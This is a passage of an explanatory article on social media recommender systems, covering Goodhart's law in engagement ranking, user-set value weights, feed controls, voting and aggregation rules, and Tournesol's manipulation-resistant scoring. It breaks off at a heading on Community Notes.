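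Replies may explain part of this. The posts people liked or reposted fitted their values, whereas Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. Arguing with a post therefore leads the feed to show more posts like it. The engagement data covered only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. If it holds up, the weight on replies does more damage than their 6.8% share of engagement in the study suggests, though X has already cut that weight since 2023.

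### Goodhart's law

A signal that tracks benefit well on ordinary posts can fail on the posts that a ranker selects. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

They then calculate the correlation between M and G among only the items with the highest M. The result depends on how common very large errors are.

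Suppose a platform has 200 videos, half worth 10 points to viewers and half worth nothing. Each video's engagement score is its worth plus an error. In each half, 95 videos have no error, four have a catchy title that adds 8 points, and one has an irresistible thumbnail that adds 30. Across all 200 videos, the correlation between score and worth is 0.83.

| Videos shown | Average score | Average worth |
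|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Top 101 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Top 6 | 23.7 | 8.3 |
| Top 2 | 35.0 | 5.0 |

Showing the 101 top-scoring videos works almost perfectly. But within that group the correlation between score and worth is already −0.50, because good videos get in without any error and worthless ones get in only with the 30-point error. Stricter selection keeps raising the average score while lowering the average worth, until the top two videos are no better on average than two picked at random. If no error exceeded 8 points, the top hundred videos would all be good, so selecting fewer would still show only good ones. Capping scores at 18 would also help, because five of the six videos tied for first place would be good.

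El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the general version. In what they call the weak form of the law, goal and error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the correlation falls towards zero very slowly, so optimising is wasteful at worst. In the strong form, the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible. The correlation then turns negative, and the average benefit eventually falls back to what it would be without any selection. The danger disappears if the goal has a much heavier tail than the error, as it might if a few posts were worth vastly more than the rest.

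One proposed rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that, with a correlation of ρ, the share of items selected should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.9 therefore allows selecting about the top half, and 0.99 allows the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. X's selection from its candidate posts is roughly that strict, so a survey model with a correlation of 0.2 is far too inaccurate.

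The rule assumes that errors are independent of the goal, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang did not measure the errors in any real feed. Dependence could make the results of optimising better or worse. In their worst case, the most harmful items have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected harm from optimising has no limit. A similar dependence may exist on social media. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they later say they dislike it.

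Testing on fixed data might not catch the problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose answers drift towards whatever the system has shown, and a test that underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest test score had a true score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best one available.

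### How far ahead a user must plan

Users can try to correct a poor objective by ignoring recommendations they do not want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how much planning this takes. In its model, a reflective part of each user decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and an impulsive part then determines how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm maximises total engagement and adapts to each user's pattern of accepting and refusing recommendations.

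One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose the singer keeps her listening for 12 tracks and calm music for 4. If she accepts every suggestion, the algorithm gets more listening by always suggesting the singer. Calm music produces more listening only if she refuses the singer more than two-thirds of the time.

When she refuses the singer, she misses a song she would have enjoyed a little, which creates a planning problem. Suppose, in a simpler set-up than Shirali's, that the feed switches permanently to calm music after five refusals in a row. Each song by the singer is worth 1 to her, and each calm selection is worth 3. Over seven recommendations, she gets 7 if she always accepts the singer and 6 if she refuses five times and then hears two calm selections. Over eight, the totals are 8 and 9. She therefore gains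 from steering the feed only if she looks at least eight recommendations ahead.

Shirali calls this minimum horizon the burden of alignment, and proves that each type of user has one. Users who plan less far ahead serve the algorithm's objective instead of their own. Users who do want the singer at work add to the burden, because they make the singer a sensible guess for everyone.

A button with no other function would let her show that she dislikes a song and still listen to it. Because pressing it takes effort, a press is credible evidence of dislike. If five presses, each taking effort of 0.2, replaced the five refusals, steering would leave her better off within six recommendations instead of eight. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) finds that users can also steer recommendations to their benefit by coordinating.

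Shirali's model assumes an algorithm that already knows how each type of user behaves, so it isn't a sound basis for estimating a specific number of swipes. But it counts against the common defence that people get the feeds they choose, because a user may know exactly what she wants and still find that asking for it takes more effort than it seems worth at the time.

### Whether satisfying preferences is enough

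Better signals bring a system closer to what people prefer, but Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question whether that would justify the system. They argue that the usual defence of recommenders is that a system estimates users' preferences and makes people better off by satisfying them. This defence needs a coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. They find none in recommender research, which relies on economic ideas that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

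What the woman at work chooses, what she prefers and what benefits her can all differ. She chooses twelve tracks by the singer, but she prefers calm music and might get the most done in silence. The recommender may also have partly created a preference, in which case satisfying it is weak evidence of a benefit.

Defenders of relying on users' preferences can reply that the alternative is worse, because someone else, probably the company, would have to decide what is good for users. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) grants that relying on preferences protects pluralism by avoiding judgments about the good life, but considers this protection fragile once AI systems shape the preferences they observe. It looks instead at the conditions under which people choose, such as whether they have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and can refuse, leave or change their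 minds.

That suggests a more defensible version of the reply, which is that preferences can be good evidence of welfare without being the same thing, and are better evidence when people formed them under such conditions. On this view, considered judgments and deliberate controls deserve much more weight than clicks, and a platform can respect its users' views without assuming that everyone who pauses over a car crash wants to see another. Khosrowi and Beck leave room for this, since they propose a research programme to supply the missing foundations.

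*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) explicitly defines welfare as net utility. It is about recommending places to go, where a bad suggestion wastes the user's trip. It proposes that the system make a safer suggestion, or none, when the net benefit is doubtful. A social feed that followed the same rule would sometimes stop showing content, which a company that sells advertising has little reason to allow.

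## Letting each user's own values shape the feed

A platform's users will want different things however well it measures what they want. One way to serve them all is to rank each person's feed by the values that person states, instead of using the same ranking weights for everyone.

### Ranking posts by basic human values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for X. Its list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory describes 19 basic values, including caring, tradition, achievement, pleasure and power, that guide behaviour across many cultures. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that share a motive next to each other and conflicting values, such as caring and power, on opposite sides. This structure suits a feed because promoting some posts means demoting others.

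A language model, GPT-4o, receives each post with its images and links and scores it from 0 to 6 on every value. A 6 means that the post strongly expresses the value, and a 0 means that it does not express it or contradicts it. Each user gives every value v a weight wᵥ between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). If sᵥ is the post's score on that value, then

post score = Σ wᵥ sᵥ

X uses the same arithmetic, but with predicted likes and replies instead of expressed values. In the example below, user 1 weights caring at 1, tradition at 0.25 and power at −1. User 2 weights caring at 0, tradition at 1 and power at 0.5.

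| Post | Caring | Tradition | Power | Score for user 1 | Score for user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers cook for a sick neighbour | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6.25 | 1 |
| A family shares a century-old recipe | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3.5 | 6 |
| A founder boasts of crushing rivals | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 2.5 |

The volunteers come first for user 1 and last for user 2, and neither ranking imposes anything on the other user.

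A post that mocks tradition scores 0 for tradition, just as a football result does, so user 2 cannot push such posts down by valuing tradition highly. Adding up the scores rewards posts that express many values at once. When people in the experiments re-ranked their feeds, value-laden posts rose.

### Whether people recognised their own feeds

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether users could see the difference when a feed was ranked by one of their values. In March 2025, 141 American X users answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. A browser extension collected up to about 270 posts from each person's feed for each of four rounds. In each round, participants saw two unlabelled lists of twenty posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they held strongly, and had to say which list contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with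 50% for guessing. Accuracy was about 90% for caring but only 47%, no better than chance, for respect, defined as not upsetting other people.

In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves, using sliders that re-ranked the feed as they were moved. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. They then tried to tell their own ranking from X's. People who had moved one slider succeeded in 72.6% of rounds, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more, with no significant further decline as the number grew. Results were similar when a random shuffle replaced X's order, so participants were not simply recognising their usual feed.

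The overall success rate was 63.4%. If people guessed at random whenever they saw no difference, they could tell the lists apart in only about 27% of rounds.

The 47 people who could move every slider chose settings that loosely matched their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. X's own ranking had favored pleasure and novelty most. The new rankings gave the biggest boost to values concerned with other people's welfare, such as caring and equality, followed by openness to change. Personal success and stability gained much less.

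These rankings had almost no relation to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also give a correlation near zero, so the figure shows only that the feeds were different. Neither study measured whether people preferred the new feed, and each person used the system for a single session. The sliders could only reorder posts that X had already selected, so a user who wanted more posts about achievement got none if X had picked none.

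### Other ways to state a preference

Schwartz's values describe what a post promotes, not its quality, so a false story about a vaccine can score high on caring if it urges parents to protect their children. Sliders for quality criteria would avoid this problem. On the Tournesol website, Hoang and colleagues also let volunteers compare videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, clarity, encouraging better habits and a low risk of backfiring. With sliders for these criteria, one viewer could favour reliable videos and another relaxing ones. However, volunteers can judge far fewer videos than a language model can label.

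Describing a feed in plain language takes users less effort than adjusting 19 sliders, and Meta now lets Threads users do this. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* explains that users can publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and makes a request, which changes their feed for 72 hours. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) reports that since June 2026 users have also been able to make such requests privately, for one, three or seven days.

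People leave out things that matter to them when they describe the feed they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the articulation gap in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. They asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like on Bluesky, a social network where anyone can build feeds for others to use. Some participants then answered questions from a language model. When one asked for news about "my community", for example, the model asked which region that meant, and the participant said northeast Ohio. The other participants revised their descriptions using written guidance.

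Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one built from their first description, 29% preferred the original and 23% had no preference. The share of posts they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. Written guidance alone made no significant difference. Interviews could make a feed too narrow, and some people found theirs repetitive. One person who had asked for Star Wars posts got more of them from the original description, because the extra requirements had diluted the main one.

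*PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) combined several controls in one Bluesky tool and tested it in two small studies, with seven and ten participants. Participants used broad controls to set a direction for their feed, buttons on posts to refine it, and filters to remove unwanted content. More controls did not necessarily feel like more work. Participants' experience depended more on whether they could check what a control had done and fix mistakes.

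Users can also choose a feed designed by a third party. A civil rights group or a religious community could offer a ranking based on its own values, and people who trust it would not have to translate those values into settings. Bluesky has allowed this since 2023. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 88,302 of its custom feeds and interviewed 24 creators for *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*. One runs a news feed restricted to verified organisations, and another promotes artists with few followers. But the creators are unpaid and get little data about what readers do. They mostly select posts by keyword, which works for topics such as gardening but cannot separate caring posts from cruel ones. Only one of the 24 ran a personalised algorithm.

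### How many people use the controls

About 49,000 of the Bluesky feeds had at least one subscriber. The typical feed among these had three, and only 121 had more than 1,000. Zhou and colleagues counted likes on a feed as subscriptions, because Bluesky does not reveal who has pinned or viewed one. Even if each of the roughly 1.3 million likes came from a different person, that would be about 4% of the 33 million accounts in the data, though some people surely use feeds without liking them.

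A similarly small share of users have used TikTok's keyword filter. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, quote TikTok's figure of 2,619,937 EU users who had filtered words or hashtags by March 2025, and complain that nobody can tell from it whether the tool works. Social Media Today puts TikTok's EU audience at 170 million in the first half of that year, so about 1.5% had used the filter. In June 2026, Instagram extended its user-editable list of topics to the main feed. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* predicts that people will ignore it, but gives no usage figures.

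Low use of controls does not prove that people are content with what they have. Chapman and Steinberg found in court documents that 77–91% of TikTok users had a daily screen-time reminder, which is on by default, while only about 1.5% used screen-time breaks, which people must turn on themselves. Yet 20–59% of users, depending on the document, had told TikTok they wanted more tools for managing their time.

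Companies can also make a choice hard to keep. The EU's Digital Services Act requires Meta to offer a feed that is not based on profiling its users. Facebook and Instagram had one, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user closed them, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court in Amsterdam and won in October 2025. The DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports that Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026. Meta stopped contesting the violation on appeal, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*. The share of Dutch users who now keep the chronological feed would be a good test of how much bad design had kept them from using it.

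Prompting people at the right moment may help more than a better settings page. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 15 people a browser extension for YouTube Shorts for ten days. Everyone could state what they wanted to see more or less of. For one group, the extension also asked short questions during viewing and kept adjusting the feed automatically. People in this group refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the prompted group's feed and 20.3% of the other group's.

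Fake controls can please people, so satisfaction remains a poor guide to whether a control works. Their effect on satisfaction may be weaker than it first seemed, though. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings, reports that a later replication found a smaller effect.

### Biased labels and aspirational settings

How well a feed follows a user's slider settings depends on how accurately its posts are labeled. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human ratings of 4,562 posts. The model was slightly closer to the consensus than a typical person. Its scores were 0.95 points from the average human rating, while individual raters were 1.07 points from the average of the other raters.

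However, closeness to the average can be misleading when people disagree about what a post means. Suppose four people rate how strongly a video of a protest expresses concern for others, and two give it 6 while two give it 0. A model that answers 3 matches the average exactly but agrees with nobody, while each person is four points from the average of the other three. This test therefore makes the people look less reliable than the model, even though they have only expressed the kind of disagreement that personal feeds are meant to respect.

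Language models also tend to reflect values common in Western countries. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may reflect these values too, and that this is hard to detect because there are no objectively correct labels to compare them with. They suggest training separate classifiers for groups of users who read posts differently. That would help with the protest video, but someone would have to decide which groups get a classifier.

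A user may give "equality" a high weight because it is admirable, then scroll past every post about it. If the weight reflects what the user values after careful thought, perhaps the feed should follow it anyway. But if the user only wanted to look good, the feed will bore them, and they may leave. A single session with sliders isn't enough to tell which is true.

The YouTube experiment offers a little evidence that people watch what they say they want. People who received prompts spent 58.7% of their watch time on videos they had said they wanted, which made up 49.3% of the feed. But the group was tiny, and the extension suggested new preferences based on what people were already watching, which would make their stated preferences match their viewing more closely.

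### What personal settings cannot settle

Personal control works best when a post mainly affects the person who sees it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that some users want to avoid unreliable posts, while others want to see them so they can talk to relatives who believe them. They also describe minority users whose descriptions of racist abuse a platform flags as hate speech under its general rules. Separate settings could serve all of these users, including those a single rule would fail.

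Health misinformation is different because it affects people who never see it. If a man skips the measles vaccine because of claims that it is dangerous, his neighbours face a higher risk of measles even when their own feeds match their values perfectly. Their sliders don't record what they think he should see. Similarly, a woman harassed by strangers can remove the posts from her own feed but not from other people's.

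A platform cannot stay neutral by letting each user decide, because showing the vaccine claims to everyone who asks for them means siding with the people who want them shown. Hoang and colleagues point out that platforms had to make decisions about health misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic, often months before bodies such as the World Health Organization did. This is why Tournesol's main question to volunteers is what should be widely recommended, rather than what they would like to watch.

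Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose limits on personal control, perhaps set democratically. For example, nobody could reduce tolerance in their feed below the population's tenth percentile. That would stop people from removing an opposing value from their feeds entirely, but it would not block the false vaccine story, because that story expresses caring. Limiting false health claims requires a judgment about truth and harm that applies to everyone's feed.

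Most users would also keep the default that someone else chose. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' system, if a user doesn't move any sliders, every post scores 0, and tied posts keep X's original order. If people used the sliders as rarely as they use TikTok's keyword filter, X would still rank more than 98% of feeds by engagement, and the choice of default would matter far more than the 19 values users could adjust.

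## Combining many people's judgements into one score

Personal settings leave some decisions open, such as how widely to recommend a video that makes false claims about vaccines. For users to decide this together, a platform needs an aggregation rule, which combines many people's judgments into one score per item. Economists and mathematicians have long studied such rules as voting systems, and two of their best-known theorems show that no rule has every property people would want.

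### What the theorems rule out

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, shows that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet three modest conditions for every possible set of rankings. First, if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B. Second, the group's order of A and B must depend only on how each voter orders those two. Third, no voter can be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

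Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result in the 1970s about rules that choose a single winner. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. If at least three options can win and the rule involves no randomness, only a dictatorship is strategyproof.

Both theorems apply to the Borda count. For example, three voters might rank four videos, with each voter's ranking giving 3 points to the first video, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last.

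| | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 3 is honest | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D | 8 | 7 |
| Voter 3 misreports | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A | 6 | 7 |

Voter 3 makes B win by pretending that A is the worst video. Every voter ranks A and B in the same order in both rows, but the group's order of the two changes, which also breaks Arrow's condition about pairs.

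Designers get around the theorems by relaxing some requirement, and Hoang advises against asking too much of any rule. A rule can use chance, for example by choosing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. Nobody then gains by lying, but an eccentric voter sometimes decides for everyone. A rule can also collect scores instead of rankings. Majority judgment, which Hoang finds promising, rates each option by a fixed quantile of its scores, usually the median. Arrow's theorem does not cover such rules, because scores contain more information than rankings, but the scores have to be comparable between people. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility, the numbers that represent one person's preferences have no natural zero or unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so somebody has to choose how to align different people's scales.

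The median is also strategyproof in one special case, when people vote on a single number and each wants the result to be as close as possible to the number they prefer. A voter who prefers a number above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating, and reporting a number below it can only move the result further from what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here because voters' preferences are restricted.

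### Models that vote on people's behalf

People cannot vote on every post. In virtual democracy, they judge a sample of cases, a computer learns a model of each person from their answers, and the models' predictions count as votes on new cases. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a food-donation system built this way, which Stray, Vendrov and colleagues later cited as an example of participation. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that chooses which charities receive surplus food from shops and canteens. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

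The researchers built 23 models: three for staff, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteer drivers and six for donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, size, local poverty, the date of their last donation and other features. The researchers used each person's answers to fit a list of weights β, so that a recipient with features x has the value β · x.

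Participants could also write a scoring rule themselves. Of the 15 who compared their own rule with the model learned from their answers, ten chose the learned model. One man kept his rule although it matched only 76% of his answers to new questions, against 90% for the learned model. He thought that policy should follow principles, not case-by-case choices, so his rule better represented what he wanted on reflection.

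For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings. Almost all participants thought some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, so each staff member's model counted more than eight times as much as each donor's. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice.

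Lee and colleagues then ran the system on 1,760 past donations.

| | Human dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 = all recipients get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

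The models spread food more evenly, favoured poorer areas and shortened the drives. However, these results came from a replay of old data in which no dispatcher overruled the models. Lee and colleagues also tested an algorithm that picked recipients at random, which spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but did not favour poorer areas. They did not test a single set of weights chosen by the staff. Such weights might have done as well as the voting models, so the results do not show that the voting produced the gain.

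*The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that participation can align an algorithm with local values, but warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing. The project did not build models for the people who ate the food, and charity staff stood in for them. All but one of the participants were white. Most participants came to think better of the organisation, but one volunteer trusted it less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

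### From comparisons to personal scores

WeBuildAI's voters were a small group whom the researchers knew, but Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos, has to combine judgments from strangers. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that has calculated Tournesol's scores since September 2023. The software first gives each account a voting right between 0 and 1, based largely on an estimate of how trustworthy the account is. It then calculates each user's personal scores, puts them on a common scale and combines them.

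The personal scores build on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a hidden score θᵢ, and the probability that a person prefers i to j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A gap of 0 between the scores means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Chess ratings use the same idea, which *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) traces to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work. That paper extends the model to answers that give the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Tournesol needs this because its contributors move a slider between −10 and 10 to show how strongly they favour one video over the other.

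Let d be the gap between two videos' scores, and y the slider position divided by 10. For each user, the software finds the scores that minimise

Σ [ln(sinh(d) / d) − y · d] + 0.01 Σ θ²

The first sum runs over the user's comparisons and the second over the videos they compared. The term −y · d favours a large gap in the direction the user chose. The logarithm counteracts this because it grows with the gap (sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows roughly exponentially). The last term pulls every score towards zero. Without it, a slider pushed all the way to one end would produce an infinite gap. For a user who has made only one comparison, slider positions of 2, 5, 8 and 10 give gaps of about 0.6, 1.7, 4.1 and 10.

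Hoang and colleagues compare the calculation to pebbles in a valley. Each pebble tends to roll to the bottom, but springs between the pebbles push them apart, and the scores are the positions where they come to rest. The model is monotone, like the later one that also learns from ratings. The software also estimates each score's uncertainty and gives uncertain scores less influence.

### Putting people on a common scale

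One user's gap of 4 may mean what another's gap of 2 means. Suppose Ana's comparisons give two videos scores of 6 and 2, while Ben's give the same videos 4 and 2. Ben's gap is half the size of Ana's, so the software could multiply Ana's scores by 0.5, which gives 3 and 1, and then add 1 to match Ben's. In general,

scaled score = s × raw score + t

where each user has their own s and t. The software estimates s from pairs of videos that two users both ordered clearly, and t from videos that both scored. It takes robust medians across many other users, so one dishonest user has little effect on anyone else's scale. The shift t matters because a person who compares only excellent videos and a person who compares only bad ones both start with scores centred on zero.

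Most contributors have compared too few videos for Solidago to put everyone's scores on a common scale directly. It therefore starts with the 100 most active users who have enough trust, puts their scores on a common scale, and then adjusts everyone else's scores to that scale.

After this scaling, the scores are comparable only by assumption. If Ana cares twice as much as Ben about which videos people see, the scaling removes that difference, and no number of comparisons could reveal the mistake. Treating everyone's gaps as equal is a moral choice, though a natural one for a system that aims to give people equal influence.

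Solidago also shifts and rescales the scores. Unrated videos have a score of 0, and contributors mostly rate good videos, so it shifts the scores until only about 15% of ratings fall below 0. It then divides them by a measure of spread chosen so that about 90% of scores lie within one unit of the median. Dividing by the standard deviation would work badly, because many scores lie more than 30 standard deviations from the mean.

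### Means, medians and regularisation

Suppose nine honest people give a video scores of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The mean and the median are both 4. If two attackers each enter 100, the mean rises to about 21.5, but the median stays at 4.

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the votes, so a vote pulls the mean harder the further away it is. The median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so every vote pulls equally hard. Tournesol's designers call this principle "one person, one unit force". An attacker can choose the direction of the pull but gains nothing by entering 100 instead of 7 if both are above the median.

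The median protects a group well against manipulation only if its honest members roughly agree. If five honest people give a video 0 and four give it 10, the median is 0. If two attackers then give it 10, the median rises to 10, while the mean rises only from 4.4 to 5.5. In Tournesol's founding paper, Hoang and colleagues point out that no algorithm can protect against a malicious majority. When honest opinion is closely divided, though, even a few attackers can change the median sharply.

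Solidago limits the jump with a regularised median, the value m that minimises

m² / (2L) + Σ w |m − x|

Here x is a user's scaled score, w is that user's voting right, and L is a constant. For uncertain scores, Solidago replaces |m − x| with a smoother curve. The first term pulls the result toward zero, more strongly the farther away it is. Adding or removing one user's vote can move the result by at most L × w. The table applies the rule to both examples, with a voting right of 1 for everyone.

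| Votes | Mean | Median | Regularised median, L = 1 | Regularised median, L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine people who roughly agree | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus two attackers at 100 | 21.5 | 4 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Five people at 0 and four at 10 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus two attackers at 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

With L = 0.1, the attackers move the result by no more than 0.2 in either example. But the same setting gives nine people who agree on roughly 4 a result of only 0.9. Raising it to 4 would take about 120 people with the same spread of opinions.

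Tournesol sets L at 0.1. It needs fewer votes for the median to reach the contributors' scores because most scaled scores are small. If everyone gives a video 1, for instance, ten full votes are enough for the median to reach 1. The website displays a result m as 100m / √(1 + m²), which always lies between −100 and 100, and recommends no video below 20. Two people with full voting rights can raise a video to 19.6 at most, so every recommendation needs at least three contributors.

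### Favouring consensus with a lower quantile

Tournesol replaces the median with the 20% quantile, a value that about a fifth of the votes fall below, to favour videos that nearly everyone finds good over videos that half the community loves and the other half detests. To compute it, the software must give votes below the score m four times the weight of votes above it. The formula printed in *Solidago* reverses these weights, which would produce the 80% quantile and defeat the stated purpose.

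Hoang and colleagues tested how changing the quantile affected the ranking of 484 videos with many comparisons. The videos that fell furthest were political or dealt with divisive subjects such as eating meat. Ranking such videos lower has a drawback as well as a benefit, because a divisive video may be accurate and important.

A lower quantile also makes it easier to suppress a video. If attackers join the nine people who roughly agreed and enter −100, then without regularisation two attackers lower the 20% quantile from 3 to 2, and a third lowers it to −100. With those three attackers, the median would still be 3.5. Regularisation limits the damage, but attackers still need fewer accounts than they would against a median.

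### What is proved about honest voting

In Tournesol's founding paper, Hoang and colleagues describe their method as only "somewhat strategyproof". *Solidago* proves that each person's influence on the combined score is at most L × w. This limit reduces the effect of lying, but it does not guarantee that honesty is always a voter's best choice.

Even a plain median can reward dishonest scoring when voters care about which video ranks higher. Suppose a voter honestly scores video A at 5 and video B at 6. Two other people score A at 3 and 7, and both score B at 4. The medians are 5 for A and 4 for B, so A ranks first. If the voter reports 0 for A instead, A's median falls to 3 and B ranks first. The median is strategyproof when each voter wants a video's final score to be close to their own honest score, but this voter wants B to rank above A.

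On Tournesol, a false comparison also passes through the personal score model and the scaling before it reaches the combined score. Each of the 100 users who set the common scale can slightly affect other people's scores. Hoang and colleagues offer no security guarantee for the whole pipeline and leave finding one as an open problem.

### Tests and size

Solidago was tested on simulated communities of 30 users and 50 videos, with each test repeated 100 times. Dishonest users scored videos the opposite way from the average honest user. Smaller values of L gave more protection against dishonest users, while larger values gave more accurate scores when most users were honest. In another simulation, users who preferred to rate good videos made the scores less accurate, especially when Solidago did almost no scaling.

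The test conditions were favourable because the simulated honest users had broadly similar preferences. The tests therefore provide little evidence about evenly divided communities, where a median is weakest. The simulations also combined scores with a regularised median rather than the 20% quantile that Tournesol uses.

By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos, or about 19 comparisons per user. The comparisons were spread very unevenly across the videos. Only 484 videos, about 1.4%, had at least 100 public comparisons from at least ten people, and these were the videos used in the quantile test. The project had not formally surveyed its users, though several active ones said that the new software interpreted their answers much better.

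Tournesol was still active in 2026, though small. Hoang remains its executive director, according to his biography in *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators* (2026). Tournesol's browser extension had over 4,000 Chrome users, according to a February copy of its Chrome listing, and its Firefox listing shows 1,707 users. The Firefox version was updated in May. Together, that is fewer than 7,000 installations, a tiny share of YouTube's audience. In 2024, measuring whether the extension changes what people watch was still listed as future work.

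### Whose judgments should count

A median does not correct for an unrepresentative group of contributors. If 70 of 100 contributors are students, their shared tastes largely determine the result, however honestly everyone votes. As one remedy, Hoang and colleagues propose predicting how non-participants would have voted, based on contributors who resemble them, and counting those predictions. This would extend virtual democracy to people who never agreed to be modelled. It would also give contributors from underrepresented groups more power, so attackers would have a reason to claim that they belong to one.

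Another proposal is liquid democracy, in which people who have no time to compare videos delegate their vote to someone they trust. It would bring in more people, but a popular delegate could become very powerful.

If five epidemiologists and 95 other people score a video about vaccines, the epidemiologists can hardly move the median, even if only they notice a serious error. Hoang and colleagues suggest working with bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to certify expertise by subject. But an expert with ten times the usual voting right can also move a score ten times as far, and so can anyone who bribes the expert or steals the account. Someone also has to decide which institutions may certify experts. In WeBuildAI, the participants agreed to give the staff extra weight, which is more legitimate than having a designer decide. But only 15 people had a say in those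 weights, and they had spent months on a single problem.

A majority can also override a minority without any attack. Suppose 70 people give a mocking video about an ethnic group a score of 1, and 30 members of that group give it −5. The median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the 30 had given the video −500. The force limit that stops attackers from exaggerating also stops people from showing how badly something hurts them. The 20% quantile would be −5, but it would be 1 if the group were only 10% of the voters.

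The quantile also gives the same power to any other fifth of the voters. If 30 of the 100 people reject vaccines, they can keep the score of an accurate measles video low just as effectively as the ethnic group can with the mocking video. The rule depends only on how many people object, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Bridging systems also take into account whether the people who approve of an item usually disagree with each other.

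## Ranking by agreement across divides

Bridging favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Its largest use so far is X's Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes on other people's posts and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

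Meta now has a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok has one called Footnotes, and Google has one for YouTube. Meta started with X's open-source algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook, Instagram and Threads will start testing Community Notes on March 18*. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) write in *Gaming Consensus* that they know of no other company that has disclosed its algorithm. These systems determine whether a note appears, and Meta's notes don't affect the post's visibility. The same kind of score could also rank a whole feed, and researchers have tested bridging feeds on real users.

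### How the system scores a note

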